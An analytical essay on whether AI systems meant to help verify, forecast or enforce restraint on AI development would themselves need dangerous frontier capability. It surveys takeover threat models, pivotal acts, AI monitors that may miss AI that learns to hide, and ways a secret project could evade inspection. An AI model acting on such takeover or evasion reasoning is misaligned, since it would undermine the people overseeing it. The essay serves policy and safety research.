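# The bootstrapping problem for AI systems that would help restrain AI development

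## What capability restraint is and how AI might help with it

Several proposals for slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would give part of the work to AI. A typical case involves two rival states building very powerful AI systems. Each fears that the race could end in disaster for everyone, and each would slow down if it could check that the other was doing the same. Neither will open its research records to the other's inspectors, who might carry the secrets home. The research organisation Forethought, in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, proposes that the two sides jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor reads all of one side's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then sends both sides a report that answers the questions and says whether it had good access and whether it found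 attempts to mislead it. The auditor's servers delete the data.

Verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, has worked between enemies before. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. An X-ray of a crate reveals little about how to build a missile, but checking AI research may require reading it. An AI could do this confidentially by reading the secret data and reporting only whether a party kept a rule. Forethought considers such confidential inspection technically difficult because the really useful versions would need very high reliability.

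If the two states did slow down, they would be practising capability restraint: deliberately slowing, steering or stopping the development of more capable AI when safety requires it. The term comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He worries mainly that people will lose control of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human), and that humanity will die or lose all power over its future.

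### Forms of restraint

In a March 2026 essay, Carlsmith describes two ways a single developer can restrain itself. A developer that is ahead of its rivals can "burn" its lead by slowing down and using the time to work on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasts. A developer can also drop out of the race, accepting that it will fall behind, because it judges the risks of continuing too high. It can still do safety research for everyone's benefit, but the developers that stay in the race will continue to create the danger.

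Other forms of restraint bind several developers at once. Under domestic regulation, a company would have to submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that its next step is safe) to a government body that builds no AI of its own. If the regulator judged the step safe, it would approve it, which is called greenlighting. The companies could keep their secrets from one another and go on competing, as aircraft makers do under the US Federal Aviation Administration. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, but domestic regulation would not bind companies in other countries.

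Agreements between states are the hardest case. No world government exists to enforce them, though treaties, export controls and inspection bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency offer partial models. Greenlighting is also harder, because if an international body employs people from both countries, each government will expect its most valuable methods to leak to the other as soon as it submits a safety case. One suggested solution is the AI inspector. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications in use. More modestly, the think tank IFP recommended in 2026 that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

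Companies have started to discuss restraint among themselves. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, July 2026) describes a staff letter asking Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits on measured capability, and that each laboratory cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's figures on one measure of capability.

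Whether a collective arrangement can hold depends on what each party would do if it trusted the others. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), likened the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith doubts that the race has to have this structure, and gives a simple model with two countries. In it, a government puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first and at 60% if its rival does. When the rival is racing, racing back lowers the risk and improves the prize. But if the risk is only 10% when neither races, a government that races alone raises its own risk of extinction by 40 percentage points.

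If extinction has a value of 0 and outright victory a value of 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of a world that the two countries share. Restraint is therefore better if the government values the shared world at more than about 0.56. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Reliable information about the other side is then very valuable, which is why so many of these proposals centre on verification. It is much less valuable if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, since that government may race regardless.

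### Compute, training and algorithmic progress

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, including those that companies have not released. Developers train these systems in two stages. First, in pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good results. Kaplan explains that this teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

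Both stages use compute, meaning the specialised chips and processing that train and run AI. People measure it in chips or operations. Compute is the natural target for restraint because it is physical and scarce. The supply of advanced chips depends on a few firms, including ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and TSMC, which makes the chips. Frontier training also needs large data centres, which use a lot of power and are hard to hide.

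Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach the same performance with less compute, is much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. If a leading developer pauses while a secret project continues with a tenth of the leader's compute, the project has to make its methods ten times as efficient to catch up. That takes about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it takes 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years. These figures assume a constant rate of progress, but a pause would probably slow the research by cutting the compute available for experiments, and AI that did the research could speed it up.

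### Three security factors and two feedback loops

Restraint is useful only in combination with other abilities. Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, names three "security factors" that decide whether a civilisation gets through the development of advanced AI:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step involves.
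- Capability restraint is the ability to hold back or steer development when safety requires it.

In Carlsmith's model, every developer has a safety range, which runs up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the systems it builds inside that range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation locates its edge, and restraint means stopping at the edge until the range has grown. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it by, and the self-control to stand still until it has gone. Carlsmith admits that the model simplifies by treating capability as a single quantity. Real systems can be strong at one task and weak at another, so an AI that is good at inspection may not be equally good at designing new AI.

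AI can change all three security factors. In *AI for AI safety*, the next essay in the series, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems do research that makes AI more capable, and the improved systems then do this research better and faster. In the safety loop, people strengthen the security factors using AI that is already safe, which lets them safely use more capable AI to strengthen those factors further. Carlsmith's strategy is to make the safety loop either outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. However, restraint also limits the safety loop, because halting frontier development stops the supply of more capable AI for safety work.

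The capabilities loop has already begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that AI does a growing part of the work of building its own next version, and Axios reported the company's disclosure in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. That share does not show how much AI speeds up research. The evaluation group METR studied that question with unusually deep access and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

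Secrecy makes inspection harder even when a company has invited the inspector. *Auditor in a box*, which proposes tools that would let outsiders audit AI developers, argues that a METR audit of a friendly laboratory and an inspection between hostile states share some problems. In both, the parties have to agree on what the inspecting system should do and what happens when it is wrong.

### The jobs proposed for AI

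A restraint-support system is an AI system that supports capability restraint by monitoring, verifying, negotiating, forecasting or enforcing. Carlsmith and Forethought, in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), propose overlapping lists of jobs for such systems. The jobs differ widely in how much they would require of the AI.

- Advising: AI helps company leaders and officials see what a planned step would lead to, so that they decide more cautiously where caution is warranted.
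- Forecasting: AI estimates how technology and its risks will develop, and a system with a strong public record could bring rival parties' expectations closer together. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) imagines forecasts of expert quality on demand, as easy to get as search results.
- Negotiating: AI delegates represent each party and search, through a neutral mediator, for deals that human negotiators would miss.
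- Verifying: AI inspectors and monitoring tools check that the parties are keeping an agreement, without exposing their secrets.
- Enforcing: AI helps to carry out an agreement's penalties or to shut down a forbidden project, for example by cyberattack.

Carlsmith counts military use of AI, the most extreme form of enforcement, among the most frightening applications on the list.

### Buying time or doing alignment research

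AI labour requires compute, so a laboratory or government with spare compute must decide how to use it. It can have AI work on restraint, which gains time, or on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment research done mostly by AI is usually called automated alignment research.

Carlsmith ranks automated alignment research first. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, and if AI accelerates capabilities research while alignment research stays at human speed, safety will fall behind. Restraint also seems harder to speed up with AI labour, since it depends on the decisions of people and institutions. Carlsmith notes that if governments could already impose a pause and lack only the political will, it is unclear how much AI labour would add, though it could still help people understand the risks better and find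 better ways to reach and enforce deals. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what succeeding at AI safety involves, would instead focus much more on gaining time once AI systems are powerful enough. This would use huge amounts of AI labour, partly to demonstrate dangers and so make people more willing to make sacrifices for coordination.

The two uses depend on each other, because alignment research takes time even when AI does it, and a pause in which nobody learns how to make AI safe only postpones the danger. A restraint agreement that allows automated alignment research must therefore permit the compute and the fairly capable AI that the research needs. Some leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a halt, would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced humans. Carlsmith expects most versions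 of that plan to take more than a decade.

Delay also does harm, because people keep dying of causes that safe superintelligence might have prevented, and the world stays exposed to wars and pandemics. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of death for an average person at about 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a pause could achieve that reduction each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

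Both uses of AI labour also assume what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, a period when AI can greatly help safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. The bootstrapping problem is the objection that a restraint-support system needs the capability that restraint is meant to hold back, or a race towards that capability. Building the system may therefore start the race it was meant to prevent, or the system may arrive too late to prevent it.

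## The objection, premise by premise

The bootstrapping problem comes down to a short argument:

1. Effective capability restraint needs help from AI.
2. The AI that can give this help is at or near the frontier.
3. Building that AI speeds up or provokes the race, or is itself dangerous.
4. So a plan to restrain AI with the help of AI needs the very thing that it sets out to prevent.

Premise 1 would be false if rival states could keep a pause and verify each other's compliance with only human inspectors and ordinary instruments. How likely that is depends on how long the pause has to last. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, guesses that a large coalition could control compute well enough to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI able to end the world. He doubts that this would work for decades, because algorithmic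 progress is so hard to check. The premise may therefore be true only of long pauses. A weaker reading of it, that AI would make restraint work better, is hard to dispute, but it does not support the conclusion, because a plan that AI would only improve can start without it.

Premise 2 would be false if a model well behind the frontier could do the job, even when people were trying to fool it. Researchers could test this by planting violations in real training records and counting how many an older model finds. The premise is also ambiguous, because the frontier moves. An AI can be among the most capable in the world today and still fall far short of what an agreement would ban, in which case building it would not break the agreement. The conclusion follows only if the AI has to be close to the banned level, which is a much stronger claim.

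Premise 3 joins three claims with "or", so its defenders need only one of them. It would be refuted only if developers built a restraint-support system (a "helper") without making other AI more capable, rivals carried on at the same pace, and thorough tests found that the helper had no workable route to power. Carlsmith takes parts of this premise seriously. His practical worries about using AI for safety include that the work will further accelerate AI capabilities and that it will give cover to people who want to push ahead with dangerous development.

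The conclusion could fail even if all three premises contain some truth. A modest AI might hold back the next, slightly stronger generation, and a stronger helper might then hold back the generation after that, so no helper would need the capability being restrained at the time.

### Four versions of the objection

Critics who raise the bootstrapping problem may have any of four complaints in mind, and evidence that answers one can leave the others standing. Four thresholds make it easier to tell them apart:

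- S is the capability that an AI needs to support restraint.
- A is the capability that it needs to automate alignment research.
- F is the capability that it needs to automate frontier AI research.
- D is the capability at which it could disempower humanity.

The threshold S depends on the job, since a forecaster and an inspector need different abilities. Carlsmith's definition of the sweet spot takes the world's defences into account, so D depends on those too. Better cybersecurity can therefore raise D without any change to the AI, and AI can help improve cybersecurity.

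In the strict circle, the version of the objection that best fits the word "bootstrapping", the helper has to be as capable as the AI that the parties want to ban. Whether this is true depends on where they set the limit. If they want to ban only AI that could disempower humanity, it is true when S is at or above D. If they want to stop sooner, before AI takes over AI research, it is true when S is at or above F. A lower limit leaves more room for error, but it also makes the agreement more likely to ban the helper it needs. The parties could make an exception for a single helper under joint control, but they would then have to agree on who runs it.

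The lateness objection is that the helper arrives after AI has automated AI research. This is true when F is below S, and Carlsmith lists a general form of it as "uneven capability arrival". Even a helper that becomes possible before F can come too late if the frontier reaches F before anyone has built the helper and persuaded the parties to accept it.

Whether building the helper fuels the race (the provocation complaint) depends on how people react, so the order of the thresholds can't settle it. The order still matters because, if S is above today's frontier, someone has to advance the frontier to build the helper. If S is below it, developers can adapt an existing model, and any provocation has to come from something else, such as a rival's fear that the inspector is a spy.

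The complaint about danger is that the helper could itself seize power, which is true when S is at or above D. Carlsmith describes a "no sweet spot" view, on which AI that could radically improve safety could also disempower humanity. He adds that the capability to disempower humanity might arrive first. Disaster would not be certain once an AI crossed D, because an AI with the opportunity to take over might not want to, but people would be relying on its motives. Carlsmith calls this region the "spicy zone". The risk there grows as the AI gains more and easier routes to power, and as fewer copies of it would have to cooperate to use one.

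These complaints need not all apply at once. If S is above F but below D, and the parties set their limit just below F, the helper breaks the limit and arrives late, but it cannot take over. If S is instead above D but below F, the helper arrives in time and stays within the limit, but it could seize power. This would happen if AI learned to manipulate people or break into computer systems well before it could do AI research by itself.

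If A is below the parties' limit, AI can do alignment research during a pause; otherwise, people have to do most of it. Carlsmith suggests that coordination might need less capability than alignment research, which would put S below A.

### A harmless ordering and a fatal one

Suppose that capability were a single score and that today's frontier stood at 50. The scores below are invented, and only their order matters.

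| Ordering | S | A | F | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 45 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Fatal | 80 | 85 | 60 | 70 |

In the harmless case, two governments agree on a limit of 65 and can build an inspector by adapting an existing model. The inspector is 20 points below the limit, so the plan is not circular. It is available before AI can automate AI research and is far too weak to take over. Developers can also continue to 60 and use AI to work on alignment while the limit holds. Provocation is still possible in principle, but nobody has to train a more powerful model to get the inspector.

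In the fatal case, all four complaints are correct. A developer that sets out to build an inspector has to push the frontier from 50 to 80. At 60, AI takes over AI research and progress may speed up sharply. At 70, a misaligned system could disempower humanity, and any limit low enough to prevent that also rules out the inspector. Rivals who watch the project will have trouble telling it from an attempt to win the race. Since AI cannot automate alignment research until 85, people would have to make the inspector safe largely by themselves.

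Many real disputes are about less clear-cut cases. If S is 58 and F is 60, whether the objection holds depends on how long the frontier takes to advance from 58 to 60 and whether governments can act in that time.

### Capability as a single line

Carlsmith's model also puts capability on a single line. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called this an obvious oversimplification, but a reasonable one in a toy model as long as readers remember that it is a toy. He objected more strongly to the "safety range", because what a company "could" deploy safely might mean what it could manage if it did everything right, what it could manage given how well its staff coordinate, or what it will in fact survive. He also asked whose lines the model shows, since each developer has its own and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he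 had already named several of these complications and had chosen simplicity over subtlety.

Wentworth's question about whose lines they are matters a great deal for restraint, because two governments could have a working inspector while a company in a third country was already past F. The relevant ordering therefore compares the helper with the most advanced developer outside the agreement as well as with the parties to it. D has a similar problem, since a helper that is safe with flawless operators may not be safe with ordinary ones.

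Measuring capability on a single line may also be a bigger problem here than Wentworth's mild comment suggests. Inspection requires careful reading, technical knowledge and skill at spotting deception. Seizing power would probably require long-range planning, hacking and persuasion. If an AI had mostly the first set of skills, a single score would be misleading about whether S is above D. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes a safety strategy based on this possibility. The AI would be made capable enough at what its users need, and incapable enough in other ways, that its effects stay bounded and people can interrupt it even if it is scheming against them.

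Carlsmith also thinks there may be many useful AI designs that are narrower, less agentic (less inclined to pursue goals on their own) or limited to short-term goals. But he expects the trade-offs to be worse than advocates of such "tool AI" tend to hope. Skills overlap, so an AI inspector that can detect dishonesty in a research team probably knows a good deal about deception.

### Yudkowsky's dilemma

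The bootstrapping problem resembles an older and more extreme one. *AGI Ruin*, published in 2022 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad range of abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. Points 5 to 9 concern the pivotal act, a single action, usually done with AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The word "pivotal" once covered catastrophes too. By late 2021, according to *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, researchers were using it for good events that ensure a win or make one much more likely.

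Yudkowsky starts by arguing that a safe AI is not enough. He notes that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. A careful developer therefore has to use its AI to stop the careless ones. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would need to be.

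He then argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning an act that would stop every rival and that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. He presents the argument as a dilemma, asking of any act that would stop every rival whether people could carry it out now, without AI.

- If they could, they would have no reason to wait for AI. Yudkowsky thinks that no such act is available, because the rivals do not want to stop and are about as capable as the people who would try to stop them.
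- If they could not, the AI has to find a way to do something that its builders were nowhere near working out for themselves. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI with this much ability is dangerous, and that its builders cannot confine the ability to the approved task. A system that can drive red cars, he says, can also drive blue ones. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the features that keep it safe.

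*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* argues that the most promising pivotal acts seem to need new science and engineering. An AI that can do such work has to direct its thinking towards results with great focus, and it is hard to build an AI with this focus that doesn't also steer events in the outside world. Gaining resources and removing threats would help such an AI achieve most goals it might have, and humans are both a potential threat and a source of resources. The essay predicts that even the most safety-conscious developers will fail to avoid this danger without breakthroughs in alignment. Humanity therefore needs to find a way to restrain AI development either before such AI exists or before it spreads.

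In terms of the thresholds, Yudkowsky claims that S is at or above D when "supporting restraint" means stopping every rival by force. If he is right, the complaints about danger and the strict circle are both correct for that kind of restraint.

However, the dilemma wrongly assumes that any task people cannot do requires an AI smarter than they are. Human experts could understand a rival's research records, for example, but they would remember the secrets, and there may be too few experts. An AI auditor of ordinary ability would avoid both problems if it ran in thousands of copies and its operators deleted what it had read.

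Yudkowsky could fairly answer that such an inspector is not pivotal. It works only where both sides have agreed to let it in, and does nothing about a developer outside the agreement. But his argument assumes that rivals will refuse to stop. Where rivals would stop if the others did, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt, a much weaker AI may be enough.

### A process spread over many institutions

Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), accepts much of the objection. He agrees that there are no pivotal weak acts, that humanity needs a large change of course, and that it would be unsafe for any single institution to try to bring about such a change. But he denies that the whole change has to come from one person, institution or AI system.

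Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but what he calls a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it in their own territory.

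Critch prefers the process partly because, on his account, intending a pivotal act causes trouble long before any AI could carry it out. The provocation complaint is that a laboratory that intends to burn the world's GPUs frightens other laboratories, which then have more reason to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other states' borders. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it for their own idea of the greater good.

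Critch concedes that a process is usually harder to achieve than an act. He does not predict that humanity will manage the coordination, and he asks readers to assume that the immune system would be enough.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about these things being scary. A vague plan can sound less frightening because nobody has described the frightening parts. His reply to the example is strong, because twenty countries that share the emitters would still need force against a twenty-first that refuses to join. But sharing the emitters does prevent any one of the twenty from controlling the whole network, which was a large part of Critch's concern.

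Other commenters on Critch's essay asked whether the monitoring could work at all. One, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, sketched a design in which separate machines inspect network traffic. These machines can send a central supervisor only alerts in a fixed format, and people review the alerts before anyone acts. The commenter thought the system could miss a rogue AI even if it was never hacked, and doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any definite behaviour.

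Another commenter argued that an imprecise detector would either shut down everything or let a rogue AI through. A precise detector that never changes would have to work against newer AI without being tested on it, while one that receives updates would give attackers a new way in. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes S will stay low. If each generation of AI is better at hiding, the detector has to improve too, and a helper that was once well behind the frontier may have to advance with it.

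In a longer comment, one reader defended keeping pivotal acts among the options. Flaws can be hard to see in a plan with many steps and participants, and committees can delay it until it is useless. The commenter also pointed out that "safer" can mean less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to be followed by one. When American regulators blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they avoided any harm from the tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. A slow and careful process could fail in the same way if somebody else built dangerous AI in the meantime. This worry is greatest when a careful project is only months ahead of careless ones, and weaker if the process begins years earlier, before anyone has built such AI.

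### Many small improvements

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's list in the same month as Critch. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) argues that no particular act has to be pivotal. Aligned AI can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and by showing convincingly how risky unaligned AI is. It can also use up the "free energy", such as easy money or poorly defended computers, that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Carlsmith calls the result a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

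Christiano also objects to the politics of the pivotal act. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory gains overwhelming power and uses it for something fairly limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. But the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond. He argues that a person would have to be extremely confident about how governments work to prefer this route to ordinary political influence.

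His main technical disagreement is about timing. He expects AI to become useful for alignment and other research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, first by suggesting ideas, then by finding problems with them and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly accelerate alignment research. He also denies that the ability to improve itself is a crucial threshold, because he expects AI to get better at this gradually. On that view, F comes at the end of a long period of gradual improvement, and the force of the lateness complaint depends on how much help people get before then.

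Christiano concedes that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that there may be no strong consensus about the danger until AI already poses a serious risk each year. He expects little time between weak systems and very strong ones. He calls not building powerful AI a difficult policy problem that needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to defect was much smaller. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would meet such a challenge, but the Covid-19 pandemic lowered his confidence. He also grants that faster alignment research would not eliminate the problem.

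Yudkowsky would probably ask whether Christiano's improvements would stop every careless developer, as he asks of every proposal. *AGI Ruin* dismisses the idea of improving public debate by having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He writes that this would be "cool", but that another laboratory would still destroy the world a few months later. He could also doubt that safe AI would use up all the free energy a rogue AI could exploit, because its operators might forbid it to break into foreign weapons systems or release machines that copy themselves. A rogue AI would not be bound by those rules.

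*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* replaces "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", a term that leaves open what form the defence would take. The new term does not remove the difficulty, because the defence still needs aligned AI that is capable enough to serve in it.

Christiano's most promising answer is that AI could help demonstrate the risk. If good evidence persuades governments to restrict powerful computers, they can stop the last developer with force they already have. The AI only has to be good enough to help produce the evidence. Christiano admits that such a policy change would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

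## How far restraint can go without advanced AI

In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* challenged premise 1, that effective restraint needs help from AI. It argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown with human inspectors and existing equipment, and that only the political will is missing. Under this proposal, known as whole-lab inspection, each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access to offices and data centres. They could read company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything.

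### Checking a slowdown step by step

Inspectors would begin by counting chips. The firms that make advanced AI chips would hand over production and sales records, and inspectors would compare the totals with the chips declared at known sites. A large gap would suggest a hidden project. Satellite images and electricity figures would provide a further check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain why tracking chips is better than searching for buildings. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training will let many sites act as one, whereas only a few firms can make the chips. The records are probably least reliable for chips a country makes for itself, because a government planning to cheat could falsify the records at the factory.

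Records of new chips would not be enough, because companies and governments already own so many. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues reject the idea of waiting until new chips outnumber old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which stays the same however many monitored chips are made.

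Owners would then have to move their chips to places where inspectors can watch them. The draft agreement bans any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement also bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller runs. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times as many operations.

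Under the 16-chip limit, someone could train a small model without approval on an unmonitored cluster, but could not reach the banned scale of 10²⁴ operations in any useful time. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format that developers commonly use for training. At 40% efficiency, 16 of them would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

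Inside a monitored site, inspectors would count the chips, install cameras to make sure none leave, and check what they are doing. The simplest option is to power the chips down, because a meter and a seal can show that a chip is off. But their owners then couldn't use them, even for harmless services. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running, but admit this would leave less warning if a country openly abandoned the agreement. If states instead dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

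Scher and Thiergart describe a compromise that lets chips run models for users but makes them inefficient for large training runs. A group of 128 chips, for example, keeps its fast internal connections but gets a very slow link to the outside. The link can carry text but not the much larger amount of data that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

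None of these measures shows what researchers are discovering, so whole-lab inspection also covers their work. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of experiments, and they could let inspectors read these records. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are meant to make AI more capable. They could also question staff, limit how long AI agents work on their own, and stop AI systems from launching training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their agreement would ban. That is few enough for governments to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

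Some companies may accept limited inspection voluntarily. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and shift compute away from research that makes AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They concede in the full version of the proposal that their basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think further measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

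### Nuclear precedents

Under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases and counted warheads. AI Frontiers uses these visits as a model for AI inspections. The visits, like the inspections at the missile factories, are a better model for counting chips than for reading research logs, because the logs themselves contain secrets.

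The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, is a closer precedent for searching for hidden sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a secret weapons programme. Inspections can still be useful when a state obstructs them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that other states can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

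### What is ready and what needs research

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so anyone cheating would have to get past all six.

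The table combines their assessment with Scher and Thiergart's.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Available immediately | Needs physical access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation needed | Depends on accomplices' loyalty and ability to lie |
| National intelligence | Already in use for other purposes | Hard for third parties to verify |
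| Slow links between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Needs physical access and monitoring |
| Secure processors attached to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation | A state may tamper with them |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | A cheat may design data to fool the test |
| Security features inside chips | Needs substantial research | Owners may have to replace insecure chips |

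Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the mechanisms they survey need years of research and development. This seems to contradict AI Frontiers, but Scher and Thiergart also think that access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can enter the data centre and read the code have less need for a tamper-proof device that monitors the chips remotely. Much of the research would therefore let governments check compliance with a rule while revealing less.

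The main disagreement is about how reliable inspectors would be. AI Frontiers compares hiding an unauthorised training run in an inspected company to taking off from an airport without air-traffic control noticing. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblowers and interviews would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how well they keep it secret. Their caution is more convincing when a government directs the cheating, because it can choose which staff inspectors meet and punish anyone who talks. AI Frontiers reports no trial of its scheme against such a government.

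### Leaks and hidden projects

Whole-lab inspection would give a rival's inspectors many of the secrets a spy would want. AI Frontiers argues that these secrets already leak. Researchers change employers, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company messaging systems, and a foreign state can bribe insiders or break into networks. Carlsmith allows that sharing secrets might change little if good security is impossible, but he expects national security officials to find such sharing very hard to accept, especially in the leading country.

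AI Frontiers' reply is strongest for general ideas, which a single researcher can remember. But a rival that could read every code repository and experiment log would learn much more than it would from an occasional spy. Scher and colleagues accept that their own agreement would risk leaks and give up the American lead. Leaks would also weaken the pause itself, because a government could use what its inspectors learn to speed up a secret project.

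Such a project might not need to be very large. At the speed and efficiency assumed above, about 16,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in six months. They would cost about $500 million at 2025 prices and draw over 20 megawatts. A single site of that size would be hard to hide from satellites and power companies. But a government could divide the chips among four sites of about 4,000 each, smaller than the 5,000-chip clusters that Scher and Thiergart describe as small to medium. Newer chips are faster, so the project would need fewer of them.

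The pause could also fail because of countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Research on algorithms is harder to detect than chips or data centres, because a few people can do much of it in an ordinary office. Carlsmith thinks the United States might become confident that China was building no new data centres but remain unsure whether a secret team was improving algorithms with compute that had escaped monitoring. He also finds the surveillance needed to rule out such teams very frightening in itself.

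Scher and colleagues propose banning this research and detecting some of it by having inspectors check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. The check works only for runs that inspectors can see.

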